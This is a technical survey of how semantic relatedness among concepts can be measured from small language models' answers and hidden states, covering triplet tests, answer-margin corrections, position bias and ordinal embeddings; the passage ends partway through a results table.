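# Concept relatedness in small language models: whether it can be read and edited

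## What relatedness is and where a language model could hold it

Semantic relatedness is how strongly two concepts are connected in meaning. A concept here is the kind of thing, event or quality that a word such as *car* stands for. Car is strongly related to road but hardly related to spoon. A language model is a program that learns to predict text from large collections of writing. The writing doesn't label which concepts belong together, but the model may still represent one concept as closer to a second than to a third. Whether small models hold such comparisons in a form that researchers can measure and change matters for representation engineering, the practice of reading and controlling a model through its internal vectors instead of its prompt.

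### Relatedness, similarity and the comparison of three concepts

Relatedness covers any relation between two concepts, while similarity covers only the extent to which they are the same kind of thing or share properties. Car and bus are similar because both are vehicles with wheels and seats. Car and road are related but not similar.

People easily confuse relatedness with similarity. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014), in *SimLex-999*, point out that WordSim-353, a popular set of human ratings, scores coffee and cup higher than car and train. Raters were asked for a "similarity score", but the instructions described the top of the scale as "very closely related". The two notions overlap. For word pairs that people produce in free association, Hill and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.65 between the strength of the association and closeness in WordNet, a database that arranges English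 words by kind. But more than a tenth of the pairs, including refrigerator and food, scored below 0.25 out of 1 on WordNet closeness.

Asking people to rate relatedness with a number causes several problems. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) lists the common ones: one annotator gives a 7 where another gives an 8, some annotators keep to one part of the scale, and a coarse scale can't record small differences while a fine one produces more inconsistency. In *Improving Reliability of Word Similarity Evaluation*, Avraham and Goldberg (2016) describe another problem, specific to word pairs. Rating all pairs on a single scale forces comparisons that make no sense, such as whether "cat" is closer to "pet" than "winter" is to "season". They propose comparing only pairs that share a word, such as "cat" and "pet" with "cat" and "animal".

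In a triplet judgment, a rater sees an anchor, such as car, and picks whichever of two options, such as bus or road, is closer to it. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, use this design because the answer is binary and needs no scale. A rater who would score the two pairs 7 and 5 makes the same choice as one who would score them 9 and 8. In a variant, raters see three items and name the odd one out. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) treats the two forms as equivalent, though an odd-one-out answer carries slightly more information because it ranks one pair above both of the others.

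*What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) notes that paired comparison avoids several biases, but the number of judgments it needs grows with the square of the number of items. The number of triplets grows even faster. 100 concepts make 4,950 pairs and 485,100 anchored triplets, so every study works from a sample. A single choice also doesn't show how much closer the chosen concept is, although the share of raters who agree on it gives some idea.

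The triplet format also doesn't specify which kind of closeness counts. If the anchor is car, bus is the better choice by similarity, but road is a reasonable choice by relatedness. With cat as the anchor, most of the human raters in the data that Linhardt and colleagues used chose meow over rat, while the choice read from the hidden states of every base model they tested was rat. *SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024), a shared test of relatedness between sentences, acknowledges that relatedness has no agreed boundary and relies on the intuitions of fluent speakers. A triplet choice therefore counts as "correct" if it matches the human majority, and choice accuracy is the share of triplets for which a model's choice is correct.

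### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Pythia-70M, a very small research model, has 6 layers, the smallest GPT-2 has 12 and Llama 3.1 8B has 32. Each layer computes an update for every token, using that token and the ones before it, and adds the update to the token's vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. The hidden state for the word *car* therefore differs from layer to layer and also depends on the words before it, so anyone describing where a model holds relatedness has to specify the layer and the context. If a word takes several tokens, the experimenter must also decide whether to use the last token's hidden state or an average across the tokens.

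After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state h into a probability for each possible next token. Every token y in the vocabulary has an output vector w(y), and its score is the dot product h · w(y), which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The probability of y is exp(h · w(y)) divided by the sum of the same expression over the whole vocabulary.

A base model has been trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests. The difference matters for tests that use questions, because a base model may follow a quiz question with another quiz question instead of an answer. The further training also changes hidden states, so a result from a tuned model may not hold for its base version. "Small" here means up to about 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This includes Pythia-70M and GPT-2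 but excludes Llama 3.1 8B.

The usual measure of closeness between two hidden states is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Take three invented vectors with three entries each: car = (2, 1, 2), bus = (2, 2, 1) and road = (−1, 2, 2). All have length 3. The dot product of car and bus is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so their cosine is 8/9, or 0.89. For car and road it is −2 + 2 + 4 = 4, which gives 4/9, or 0.44. On this measure bus is closer to car. Doubling every entry of bus would change nothing, because cosine ignores length. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same.

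### Why predicting text might teach relatedness

The linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps", and a model trained to predict the next token learns about words from the contexts they appear in. Both *car* and *bus* can follow "she parked the". To give both a high probability, their output vectors must both have large dot products with the same hidden state. Training on thousands of shared contexts pushes the two output vectors towards the same direction. On the input side, "the car" and "the bus" have many continuations in common, so training also favours similar hidden states for them.

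Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, work this out for a simplified model in which the vector for each context can take any value. They start from a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, with a 1 if the word ever follows the context and a 0 otherwise, and subtract each column's average. If two words out of four fit a context, those two get +0.5 and the others −0.5. Words that fit the same contexts therefore have the same row. As training proceeds, the word and context vectors approach the main factors of a matrix that this table closely approximates, and the model learns the largest factors first. In a toy collection of sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", the largest factor separated animals from plants, and the next separated mammals such as dog and cat from trout and eagle. The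 proof requires vectors with at least as many entries as the vocabulary has words. Real models have far narrower vectors, so the result shows what the training objective favors but does not describe the geometry of any actual model.

This pressure favours words that can replace each other, such as "car" and "bus". "Road" seldom fits the same slot as "car", but its presence makes "car" more likely elsewhere in the passage. Among researchers of older word-vector models, a common view was that wide context windows favour association and narrow ones favour similarity, according to Hill and colleagues, whose own tests did not support the advantage of narrow windows. A language model predicts from both near and distant words, and its objective does not single out similarity or association.

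Antonyms often appear in the same contexts, as in "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", an example from *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Standard embedding models therefore place hot near cold. Synonyms also share contexts, and *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu, 2016) attributes the confusion between the two relations to writers being able to substitute either kind of word in the same place. The closeness of antonyms is correct as a measure of relatedness, because opposites are strongly connected in meaning, but a researcher would be wrong to read it as sameness of meaning. The information that separates the two relations may still be present in a form that cosine misses. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera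 and Scherp, 2026) found that cosine hardly distinguished synonyms from antonyms in the base models Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, but a trained classifier could pick out the antonyms in all three.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

Suppose a model picks bus over road as closer to car. A researcher might claim that the model answers such questions correctly, that its hidden states contain information about how related the words are, that the model uses this information to answer, or that changing the information changes the answer. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

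A forced-choice test restricts the answer to a fixed set of options and checks whether the model chooses correctly. The experimenter can read the written reply or compare the probabilities of the options. The answer margin is the log-probability of one option minus that of the other. If "bus" has a probability of 0.20 and "road" 0.05, the margin is ln 4, or about 1.39. The margin can be calculated even for a base model that never replies with just one of the options. But a model can also favour "bus" because it is the more common word or because the prompt names it first, so a correct answer alone is poor evidence about hidden states.

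Distances and probes give evidence about what hidden states contain. A cosine comparison requires no training, so the experimenter cannot have trained the answer into it. A probe is a small classifier or distance function trained on hidden states. It can find information that cosine misses, but it can also simply memorise which label goes with which word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) controls for this in the base models Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B by training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its score from the first probe's.

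Passing this check does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. What a probe can read and what the model uses can change differently during training. For several concepts, Wang and colleagues saw probe scores rise and level off while the prediction loss became more sensitive to the same directions and then less so. To test whether the model uses the information, an experimenter has to remove it and measure whether the model's performance falls. The experimenter also has to compare the result with the effect of removing something arbitrary of the same size, since almost any damage can lower a score.

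Testing whether changing the information changes the answer requires editing the model's hidden states, for example by adding a steering vector, and then measuring the model's output. Diera and Scherp edited hidden states but measured the effect on their probe, so they make no claim about the tokens the model predicts. Even a change in the answer would not prove that the model ordinarily uses the information, because a strong edit can produce a hidden state that never occurs with normal text and change the answer through a mechanism the model does not otherwise use.

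### Directions, and a relation among three concepts

The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of its hidden states. If so, researchers can measure how strongly a hidden state represents a concept by how far it extends along the concept's direction, and change that strength by adding a vector along the same direction.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, on which a model represents every feature it uses linearly, from a weak one, on which it represents some of them linearly. One counterexample to the strong version is that GPT-2 small arranges the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is definite only when it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. The best direction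 for detecting a concept can also differ from the direction the model uses for it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility, with an example in which the vectors for cat and happy overlap, yet a probe for each concept reads it perfectly by pointing in a slightly different direction from its vector.

"Closer to" raises a further difficulty, because it is a relation among three concepts and not a property of one. For vectors scaled to length 1, the comparison comes to

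cos(a, b) − cos(a, c) = a · (b − c)

where a is the anchor and b and c are the options. The anchor itself supplies the direction along which the options compete, so a new anchor brings a new direction. With the invented vectors above and car as the anchor, the result is +4/9 in favour of bus. Replace car with street = (−2, 2, 1) and it becomes −7/9, in favour of road, although neither option has moved. No single direction for closeness could give both answers.

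A model could instead hold such comparisons in the arrangement of its concept vectors. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) looked for such an arrangement in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. They made vectors for 18 water words, such as icy water and boiling water, and for temperatures in degrees Celsius. They then took differences within each group, such as from icy water to boiling water and from 1 °C to 100 °C. Corresponding differences were almost at right angles across the two groups, with a mean cosine of 0.07, so the groups shared no clear direction for "warmer". However, the distances among the differences followed a similar pattern in both groups, with a rank correlation of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when the researchers shuffled the labels. This is evidence about what the hidden states contain, but it does not show whether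 the model uses the shared pattern.

Other work represents a relation between two concepts as a linear map, a matrix that turns one vector into another. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) fits maps from a concept to its more general parent, with separate maps for different subject areas and depths of the hierarchy. Each map covers one named relation, so it captures only part of relatedness, which includes all relations.

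The remaining possibility is that the model holds relatedness in a hidden state specific to the prompt. When a prompt asks whether bus or road is closer to car, the hidden state at its final token can contain information about all three words. "The first option is closer" is then a property of that single state, and it could have its own direction even if closeness in general has none.

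## What models answer when asked which concept is closer

The most direct way to test a model on a triplet is to ask it. A base model may not answer a question, so the experimenter writes a text in which the answer is the natural next word, for example:

"Of bus and road, the one closer in meaning to car is"

The experimenter then compares the probabilities of "bus" and "road" as the next token, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

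The experimenter can also put a few solved examples before the question, such as "Of pillow and river, the one closer in meaning to bed is pillow." These show the model the format and can indicate which kind of closeness counts. Examples that match dog with wolf favour bus as the answer for car, while examples that match bed with sleep favour road.

The hint matters because people and models can apply different standards to the same words. Among the triplets where models disagreed with most people, Linhardt and colleagues found that people matched dryer with lint where the models chose dishwasher, and surfboard with pier where the models chose toothbrush. The researchers warn that a few examples can't support a firm conclusion.

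Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave the models no solved examples. They asked which of two items was "most similar" to a third and requested only the item's name. For base models, they ended the prompt with "Answer:" so that an item's name would be a likely continuation.

### The answer margin and the order of the options

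For a prompt x with options b and c, the answer margin log P(b | x) − log P(c | x) is positive when the model gives b a higher probability than c. Many models give an option a higher probability because of its position in the prompt. Averaging the same margin over two prompts, one with the options in each order, corrects for this.

Suppose the margin for bus over road is +0.6 when the prompt lists bus first and −0.6 when it lists bus second. The average is zero, so the model's choice depended only on position. Now suppose the margins are +0.9 and −0.3. The choice still changes with the order, but the average is +0.3, a small preference for bus. Half the difference between the two margins measures the effect of position, which is 0.6 in both cases. This assumes that position shifts the margin by the same amount toward whichever option comes first.

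Many tests label the options A and B and read the probabilities of the letters instead of the words. These labels can strengthen a model's preference for one position. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), which tests models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, cites earlier work that identified option labels as one main cause of position preferences. It also shows that if every option appears equally often in every position, the spread in how often the model picks each letter equals the share of questions on which its choice changes with the order, multiplied by how strongly its answers to those questions favour one letter.

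The identity shows why counting letters isn't enough. Suppose a model is asked about 100 triplets, each in both orders, and its choice of concept changes with the order on 40 of them. If it answers A in both orders on all 40, A makes up 70% of all answers and the bias is obvious. If it answers A both times on 20 and B both times on the other 20, each letter makes up exactly half of all answers, even though the order still decides the choice on 40 triplets.

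Small models seem especially prone to this. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, which was trained further after learning to predict text, varied strongly with which of four positions held the correct answer. The test used general-knowledge questions, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect on triplets. Adding five solved examples from a standard collection made this model's bias worse. Experimenters who use solved examples should therefore put the correct option first in half of them.

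Another approach avoids option order altogether because the model never sees the options together. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) compares lettered questions with this method, which appends each option to the question separately and compares the log-probabilities. For a triplet, the experimenter could compare "bus" and "road" as continuations of "A car is closely related to a".

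When each option is scored separately, the model can't weigh one against the other. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), which tested models of 7 billion parameters and above on healthcare exam questions, found notably lower scores with this method than when the models were prompted with the full question. The researchers attribute part of the gap to the loss of reasoning by elimination. Triplets need little elimination, but seeing both options may help a model identify what kind of closeness the question is about.

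### Words that are likely under any prompt

Averaging over orders doesn't remove a preference for the more common word. If a model is generally more likely to produce "bus" than "road", the margin will favour "bus" for almost any anchor.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem. A model spreads its probability over all possible strings, including many that express the same idea, so a correct answer can score poorly when a more common wording takes most of the probability. For example, a model asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water may give "bathtub" a high probability, which leaves little for "whirlpool bath" even when that is the only correct option listed. Similarly, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when "USA" was written as "U.S. of A."

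Their correction divides the probability of an option after the full prompt by its probability after a short, neutral piece of the prompt:

score(y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x₀)

Here x is the full prompt and x₀ is the neutral piece, such as "the answer is:". The score measures how much more likely the question makes the option. For a triplet, x₀ can be the same prompt with a neutral word such as "it" in place of the anchor. The corrected margin is then the margin with the anchor minus the margin with the neutral word.

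In the earlier example, the margin for "bus" over "road" was 1.39. If the anchor was "car", and the probabilities without it are 0.12 for "bus" and 0.04 for "road" (again invented figures), then the margin without the anchor is ln 3, or 1.10. The word "car" adds only 0.29 to the preference for "bus".

Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on GPT-2 and GPT-3, both base models, with 16 sets of multiple-choice questions. The correction gave the best or joint best accuracy on 69% of the sets with the smallest GPT-2, which has 125 million parameters, and on 80% with the 1.6-billion-parameter version. The gain could be large. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 rose from 33.2% accuracy with raw probability to 44.7% with the correction.

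They also scored the options after the neutral text alone. On COPA, where the model picks the likelier of two causes or effects of an event, GPT-2 125M chose correctly 56.4% of the time without seeing the event and 61.0% with it. Guessing gives 50%, so an experimenter who knew only the second figure would greatly overestimate how much the model uses the event. A triplet test needs the same check, with the anchor left out.

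The correction doesn't always help. Raw probability did best on a set of easy science questions, perhaps because stock phrases were often the right answers there. An average over tokens did best on HellaSwag, where many wrong options are strange even without the context, so an option's general likelihood is useful evidence. In a triplet test with single words, a word's general likelihood isn't evidence of how close it is to the anchor, so the case for the correction is stronger.

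Holtzman and colleagues also removed the competition by reversing the question. They compared the probability of "the bar closed" after "it was 3 a.m." and after "it was crowded", rather than the probabilities of those two reasons after "The bar closed because", so the scored text was the same in both cases. For GPT-2 1.6B, this raised the accuracy of raw probability from 69.0% to 73.0%, about as high as the corrected score on the original questions. For a triplet, one could similarly compare the probability of "car" after "A bus is closely related to a" and after "A road is closely related to a". How common "bus" and "road" are then matters much less, and their order doesn't need balancing because they appear in separate prompts.

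### Options of several tokens

Some concepts take more than one token. The log-probability of such an option is the sum over its tokens, each conditional on the ones before:

log P(y | x) = Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

Each extra token can only lower the sum, so longer options tend to score lower. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics test, therefore reports scores divided by the number of tokens. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this division works partly because rare expressions tend to have more tokens, which makes length a proxy for how unlikely the option was to begin with.

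Dividing by the number of tokens can overcorrect. In another invented example, "taxi" is one token with a log-probability of −2.5, and "hot-air balloon" is four tokens with log-probabilities of −2.0, −0.5, −0.2 and −0.1. "Taxi" scores higher than the balloon's sum of −2.8 but far lower than its average of −0.7, which is high mostly because "balloon" is almost certain after "hot-air". Subtracting the score without the anchor works better, because the later tokens are nearly certain there too and cancel out. The simplest precaution is to choose concepts that are single tokens in the model being tested.

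A model assigns separate probabilities to "bus", "Bus" and either of these with a space in front. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system for judging statements about images. The system adds up the probabilities of all such variants of a word, then takes the logarithm and calculates a margin. The same step works for triplets and prevents differences in spacing from deciding the answer.

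### Probabilities against written answers

Researchers can also let the model write a reply and check which option it contains. This doesn't measure how strong the preference is, since probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 can produce the same word. Researchers must then decide how to handle replies that contain neither option.

For most open models in *Macaron* (2026), a multilingual test of cultural reasoning, probabilities and written answers gave similar accuracy. The main exception was the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 54.2% with probabilities but 38.8% with written answers on English multiple-choice questions. The researchers attributed the gap to formatting errors, not gaps in knowledge. However, *Bits or permutations?* cites a comparison in which written answers were more stable than probabilities when the options were reordered, in cases where the two methods disagreed.

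An experimenter chooses the prompt and the way to read the answer separately. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, varied the prompt and read probabilities throughout. In one test, the model had to tell a plausible ending from an implausible one, such as "arrow" from "interview" after "The archer released the". The direct method compared the probabilities of the two words after that phrase. In the other methods, Hu and Levy asked the model about the sentence, for example which of the two words was more likely to come next. For these questions, they averaged over both orders of the options.

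They tested three instruction-tuned Flan-T5 models (80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters) and three versions of GPT-3 on 395 such sentence pairs, as well as on next-word prediction and grammar. The direct method nearly always did best. The exceptions included the two more heavily trained GPT-3 models on the plausibility test. The further a question departed from plain prediction, the more weakly its results correlated with the direct ones. In the grammar test, every model that scored above chance did better when asked about two sentences together than when asked about each alone. This favours the triplet format over separate ratings, although judging grammar is different from judging relatedness.

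Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer a question can't prove that it lacks the knowledge, because its probabilities may contain the distinction even if its answer doesn't reflect it. They also describe the opposing view of the linguist Roni Katzir, who argues that a language model's failures are failures of competence because it always computes the same distribution from the same text, whereas a person may correct a slip given more time. His argument shows that the model fails on that prompt, but not that it would fail on a different one. Hu and Levy acknowledge that including solved examples in the prompt, which they didn't try, might bring the results of the two methods closer together.

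Relatedness is harder to test directly than plausibility. Models are trained to predict words like "arrow" after "The archer released the", but no next word in an ordinary sentence directly shows which of two concepts is closer to "car". The probability of "road" in a passage about cars measures association in text, which is only part of relatedness. Asking the model which concept is closer covers more of relatedness, but requires the model to understand the question. Reporting both measures makes it easier to see which of these problems affects a result.

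### Turning answers into a map of concepts

Ordinal embedding combines thousands of triplet answers into a map in which related concepts lie close together. It is called ordinal because it uses only the order of the distances, not their size. If the answer is that car is closer to bus than to road, the distance from car to bus on the map should be smaller than the distance from car to road.

The method gives every concept i a point xᵢ in a space of d dimensions. Let D(i, j) be the squared distance between two points. The probability that the answer for anchor i is j instead of k is

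P(j over k | i) = f(D(i, k) − D(i, j))

where f rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when the two distances are the same. A common choice is the logistic function, f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t). The algorithm starts from arbitrary points and moves them to make the observed answers as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log P over all answers.

Suppose a map has car at (0, 0), bus at (1, 0) and road at (0, 1.5). The squared distances from car are 1 and 2.25, so the logistic version gives bus a probability of f(1.25), or 0.78. If the model answered "bus", this triplet adds 0.25 to the sum. If it answered "road", the triplet adds 1.50, and the algorithm moves road closer to car and bus further away, to the extent that this fits the other answers.

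The map can be built from a fraction of the possible triplets. For n concepts in d dimensions, the number required grows roughly as d · n · log n. Studdiford and colleagues used 128 concepts and 30 dimensions, and estimated needing at least 26,900 answers, which matches 30 × 128 × log₂ 128. They collected 35,000 per model, about 3% of the 1,024,128 possible anchored triplets.

Answers about order can't fix a map's orientation, so two maps may differ only by a rotation. To compare them, researchers rotate, shift and rescale one map to fit the other as well as possible, a step called Procrustes alignment. Studdiford and colleagues then calculate

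R² = 1 − (remaining squared error) / (total squared variation in the human map)

A value of 1 means a perfect match.

The algorithm produces a map even from random answers, so researchers withhold some of the triplets and test whether the map predicts them. Using a map also assumes that distance is the same in both directions and that two concepts very close to a third can't be far from each other. People may put both rat and meow close to cat, but rat and meow have little to do with each other. A single map therefore suits similarity better than relatedness, which mixes many kinds of relation.

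### Reptiles and tools: an early comparison across tasks

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, used such maps to test whether different tasks reveal the same structure. They chose 30 concepts, half reptiles and amphibians and half tools. For the human data, they took existing feature lists from Dutch-speaking Belgians and had American workers make 3,600 triplet judgments and rate all 435 pairs from 1 to 7. They then built a map from each task.

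The human maps agreed well despite differences in language, country and decade. The squared Procrustes correlation, the share of variation in one map that the other accounts for, was 0.96 between features and triplets, 0.84 between features and ratings, and 0.72 between triplets and ratings.

The researchers gave GPT-3 the same three tasks, with the same triplets. GPT-3's triplet map accounted for 80% of the variation in the human triplet map and predicted 78% of GPT-3's withheld answers. The human triplet map predicted 75% of people's withheld answers, which equalled the average agreement between participants. The map from GPT-3's ratings accounted for only 14% of the variation in the human triplet map, and for less than half of the variation in GPT-3's maps from the other two tasks.

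Suresh and colleagues suggest that the model may lack a stable conceptual core and organise its concepts differently for each prompt. The ratings also support a more modest explanation, that a model may have a consistent structure but be poor at expressing it as a number from 1 to 7, just as Hu and Levy's models were poor at reporting their own word probabilities. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because it used only one form of prompt for most of each task. When the researchers had models reason step by step, the maps came closer to the human ones, but agreement between tasks improved for only some of the models.

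The strong triplet result is also easy to overinterpret, because reptiles and tools are so different that a map can score well by separating the two groups and getting little else right. Within each group, GPT-3's triplet map looked very different from the human one.

Other models failed on easy cases. The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5-XXL and FLAN-UL2 both answered "alligator" when asked whether a shovel was more like an alligator or a spanner. When the options for shovel were caiman and crocodile, FLAN-UL2 answered "dangerous". All the models in these triplet tests had well over 3 billion parameters, so the study is useful here mainly for its method and its warning about relying on a single task.

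### Size and instruction tuning

Studdiford and colleagues applied the method to 77 open models with about 100 million to 42 billion parameters. Their 128 concepts, such as lion, banjo and car, came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. The human map was based on 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. A different algorithm produced this map, but the two algorithms gave almost identical maps (R² = 0.99) for 77 concepts with anchored human judgments.

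Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a human-like map. With other properties held constant, instruction-tuned models had an R² about 0.13 higher. Larger models also did better on average, with a correlation of 0.45 between the number of parameters and R². But size explained nothing further once the researchers accounted for properties such as tuning, layer width and how much text a model can take in. Instruction tuning was also a strong predictor in a second test, which used 213 emotion words. The researchers point out that these findings are correlational, because they compared existing models and didn't train any.

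The small models for which the study gives scores both before and after tuning show a less even picture:

| Model | Parameters | R², base | R², tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 0.092 | 0.085 |
| AMD-OLMo | 1 billion | 0.113 | 0.108 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 0.123 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.126 | 0.321 |
| Instella | 3 billion | 0.241 | 0.374 |

Tuning made little difference in models with 1 billion parameters or fewer, but a large difference in those with 2 and 3 billion. Five pairs from different developers are too few to establish a threshold. Among the Gemma 3 base models, size alone had little effect on the score. The versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters scored 0.147, 0.127 and 0.143, while their tuned counterparts all scored above 0.43. The tuned Qwen2.5 14B had the highest score of any model, 0.492.

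Studdiford and colleagues conclude that tuning brings a model's representations closer to human ones, but their data fit equally well with the explanation that tuning makes a model better at answering the question. The models generated written replies using the default random sampling, and the base models had no solved examples to follow. A base model that continued "Answer:" with something irrelevant would produce a poor map whatever its hidden states contained. The scores also correlated at 0.68 with IFEval, a test of following instructions, but more strongly, at 0.74, with a broad test of reasoning and knowledge.

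Studdiford and colleagues also built a map from fastText, a much smaller system that learns one fixed vector per word from ordinary text, and found that its agreement with people was notably high. This counts against the idea that text prediction leaves base models with little knowledge of similarity. If such a simple system can learn this structure from text, the base models' low scores are probably due in part to how they were tested. Order-averaged and corrected margins, with solved examples, would be a fairer test, but the study didn't use them.

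### What an answer can establish

A good result is informative if the experimenter has ruled out simpler explanations. One strong control keeps the two options and changes the anchor. With bus and road as options, the margin should favour bus when the anchor is taxi and road when it is pavement. Subtracting one margin from the other cancels any general preference for either word. If the margin changes sign as it should across many such pairs, in both orders and with several wordings, the model's output depends on how the anchor relates to the options.

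This still doesn't show how a model arrives at its answers. It could give the same answers by comparing the distances between three vectors or by relying on how often "taxi" and "bus" appeared in the same sentence in its training data. An ordinal embedding doesn't show which method the model uses, because it summarizes the answers and its dimensions need not correspond to anything in the hidden states.

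A bad result is harder to interpret. Adding easy triplets, such as shovel with spanner and alligator as the options, helps to find the cause. If the model fails on these too, it probably can't handle the format, and its score on the difficult triplets is weak evidence of what it has learned. If it fails only on the difficult ones, that is better evidence of a gap in its knowledge, or of a standard of closeness that differs from people's.

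## Distances between hidden states compared with human judgments

A researcher can use a model's hidden states to find which of two concepts is closer to a third. The model processes car, bus and road separately, without being asked a question, and the researcher checks whether the vector for bus or road is closer to the vector for car. This method needs no training and works even on base models that don't answer questions, but it can't show whether the model uses these distances.

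### How to read a choice from three vectors

The researcher runs the model on each word and records the hidden state at one layer. The model's choice is the option whose hidden state has the higher cosine similarity to the anchor's. Repeating this for every triplet gives a choice accuracy for that layer.

When a word is split into several tokens, only the last token's state can reflect the whole word, because a token's state doesn't depend on anything that comes after it. If a tokenizer splits "watermill" into "water" and "mill", the state at "water" is the same as it would be for "waterfall". *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), which tests Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, describes using the final token as standard practice in probing studies of such models. Averaging over the tokens makes more sense in BERT, an older kind of model in which every token's state can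 depend on the whole input. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) averages this way for its BERT comparison.

The researcher must also decide whether to give the model the word alone or in a context. Isolated words are unusual input for a model trained on running text. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, measured the effect of adding text before a word in seven text-embedding models, which are trained to turn a whole text into one vector. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the rank correlation with the human similarity ratings in SimLex-999 was 0.286 with bare words and 0.567 when the phrase "Represent the semantic concept:" came first. Adding only a space before the word raised it to 0.495. Many tokenizers use different tokens for a word with and without a preceding space, and the version with the space is the usual one inside a sentence. Embedding models are trained differently from base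 models, so the effect may not be the same size in base models.

Context can also specify which meaning of an ambiguous word such as "bat" the researcher wants, but the surrounding words then affect the word's hidden state too. Researchers can keep this effect roughly constant by putting the same short phrase before every word, or they can average each word's hidden states over many sentences.

Studies disagree about the best layer. *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (2020) found that BERT-type models hold knowledge about words mostly in the lower layers, but spread over several of them, so averaging across layers worked better than using any single one. For the 32-layer Llama-2, *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Liu and colleagues that information about word meaning peaks around layers 6 to 8. Their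 task was to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, which is different from comparing three words.

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) tracked ambiguous words through the layers of GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The states for different meanings were furthest apart in the middle layers and partly converged again in the late ones, while the model's next-word predictions differed most at the end. A high cosine similarity between two states in a late layer therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the distinction between the meanings.

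### The three-terms test

The most direct evidence on triplets comes from Linhardt and colleagues. They used the three-terms dataset that Borghesani and colleagues published in 2023, which contains 10,107 triplets made from 6,433 words. For 2,555 of the triplets, a pool of 1,322 people judged which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, with at least 17 judgments per triplet. Linhardt and colleagues excluded triplets with tied votes and kept the other 2,539.

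They tested 32 models, 17 base and 15 instruction-tuned, with 270 million to 9 billion parameters. In each layer they recorded three things: the output of the attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens; the output of the following step, which processes each token separately; and the running total that passes to the next layer. They scored all three at every layer and reported each model's highest accuracy. The table shows the models with up to 3 billion parameters that have both base and instruction-tuned versions, and some larger models for comparison.

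| Model | Base, hidden states | Tuned, hidden states | Tuned, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenELM-270M | 0.79 | 0.79 | none valid |
| OpenELM-450M | 0.82 | 0.81 | none valid |
| OpenELM-1.1B | 0.81 | 0.80 | none valid |
| OpenELM-3B | 0.77 | 0.77 | none valid |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
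| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Minitron-4B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

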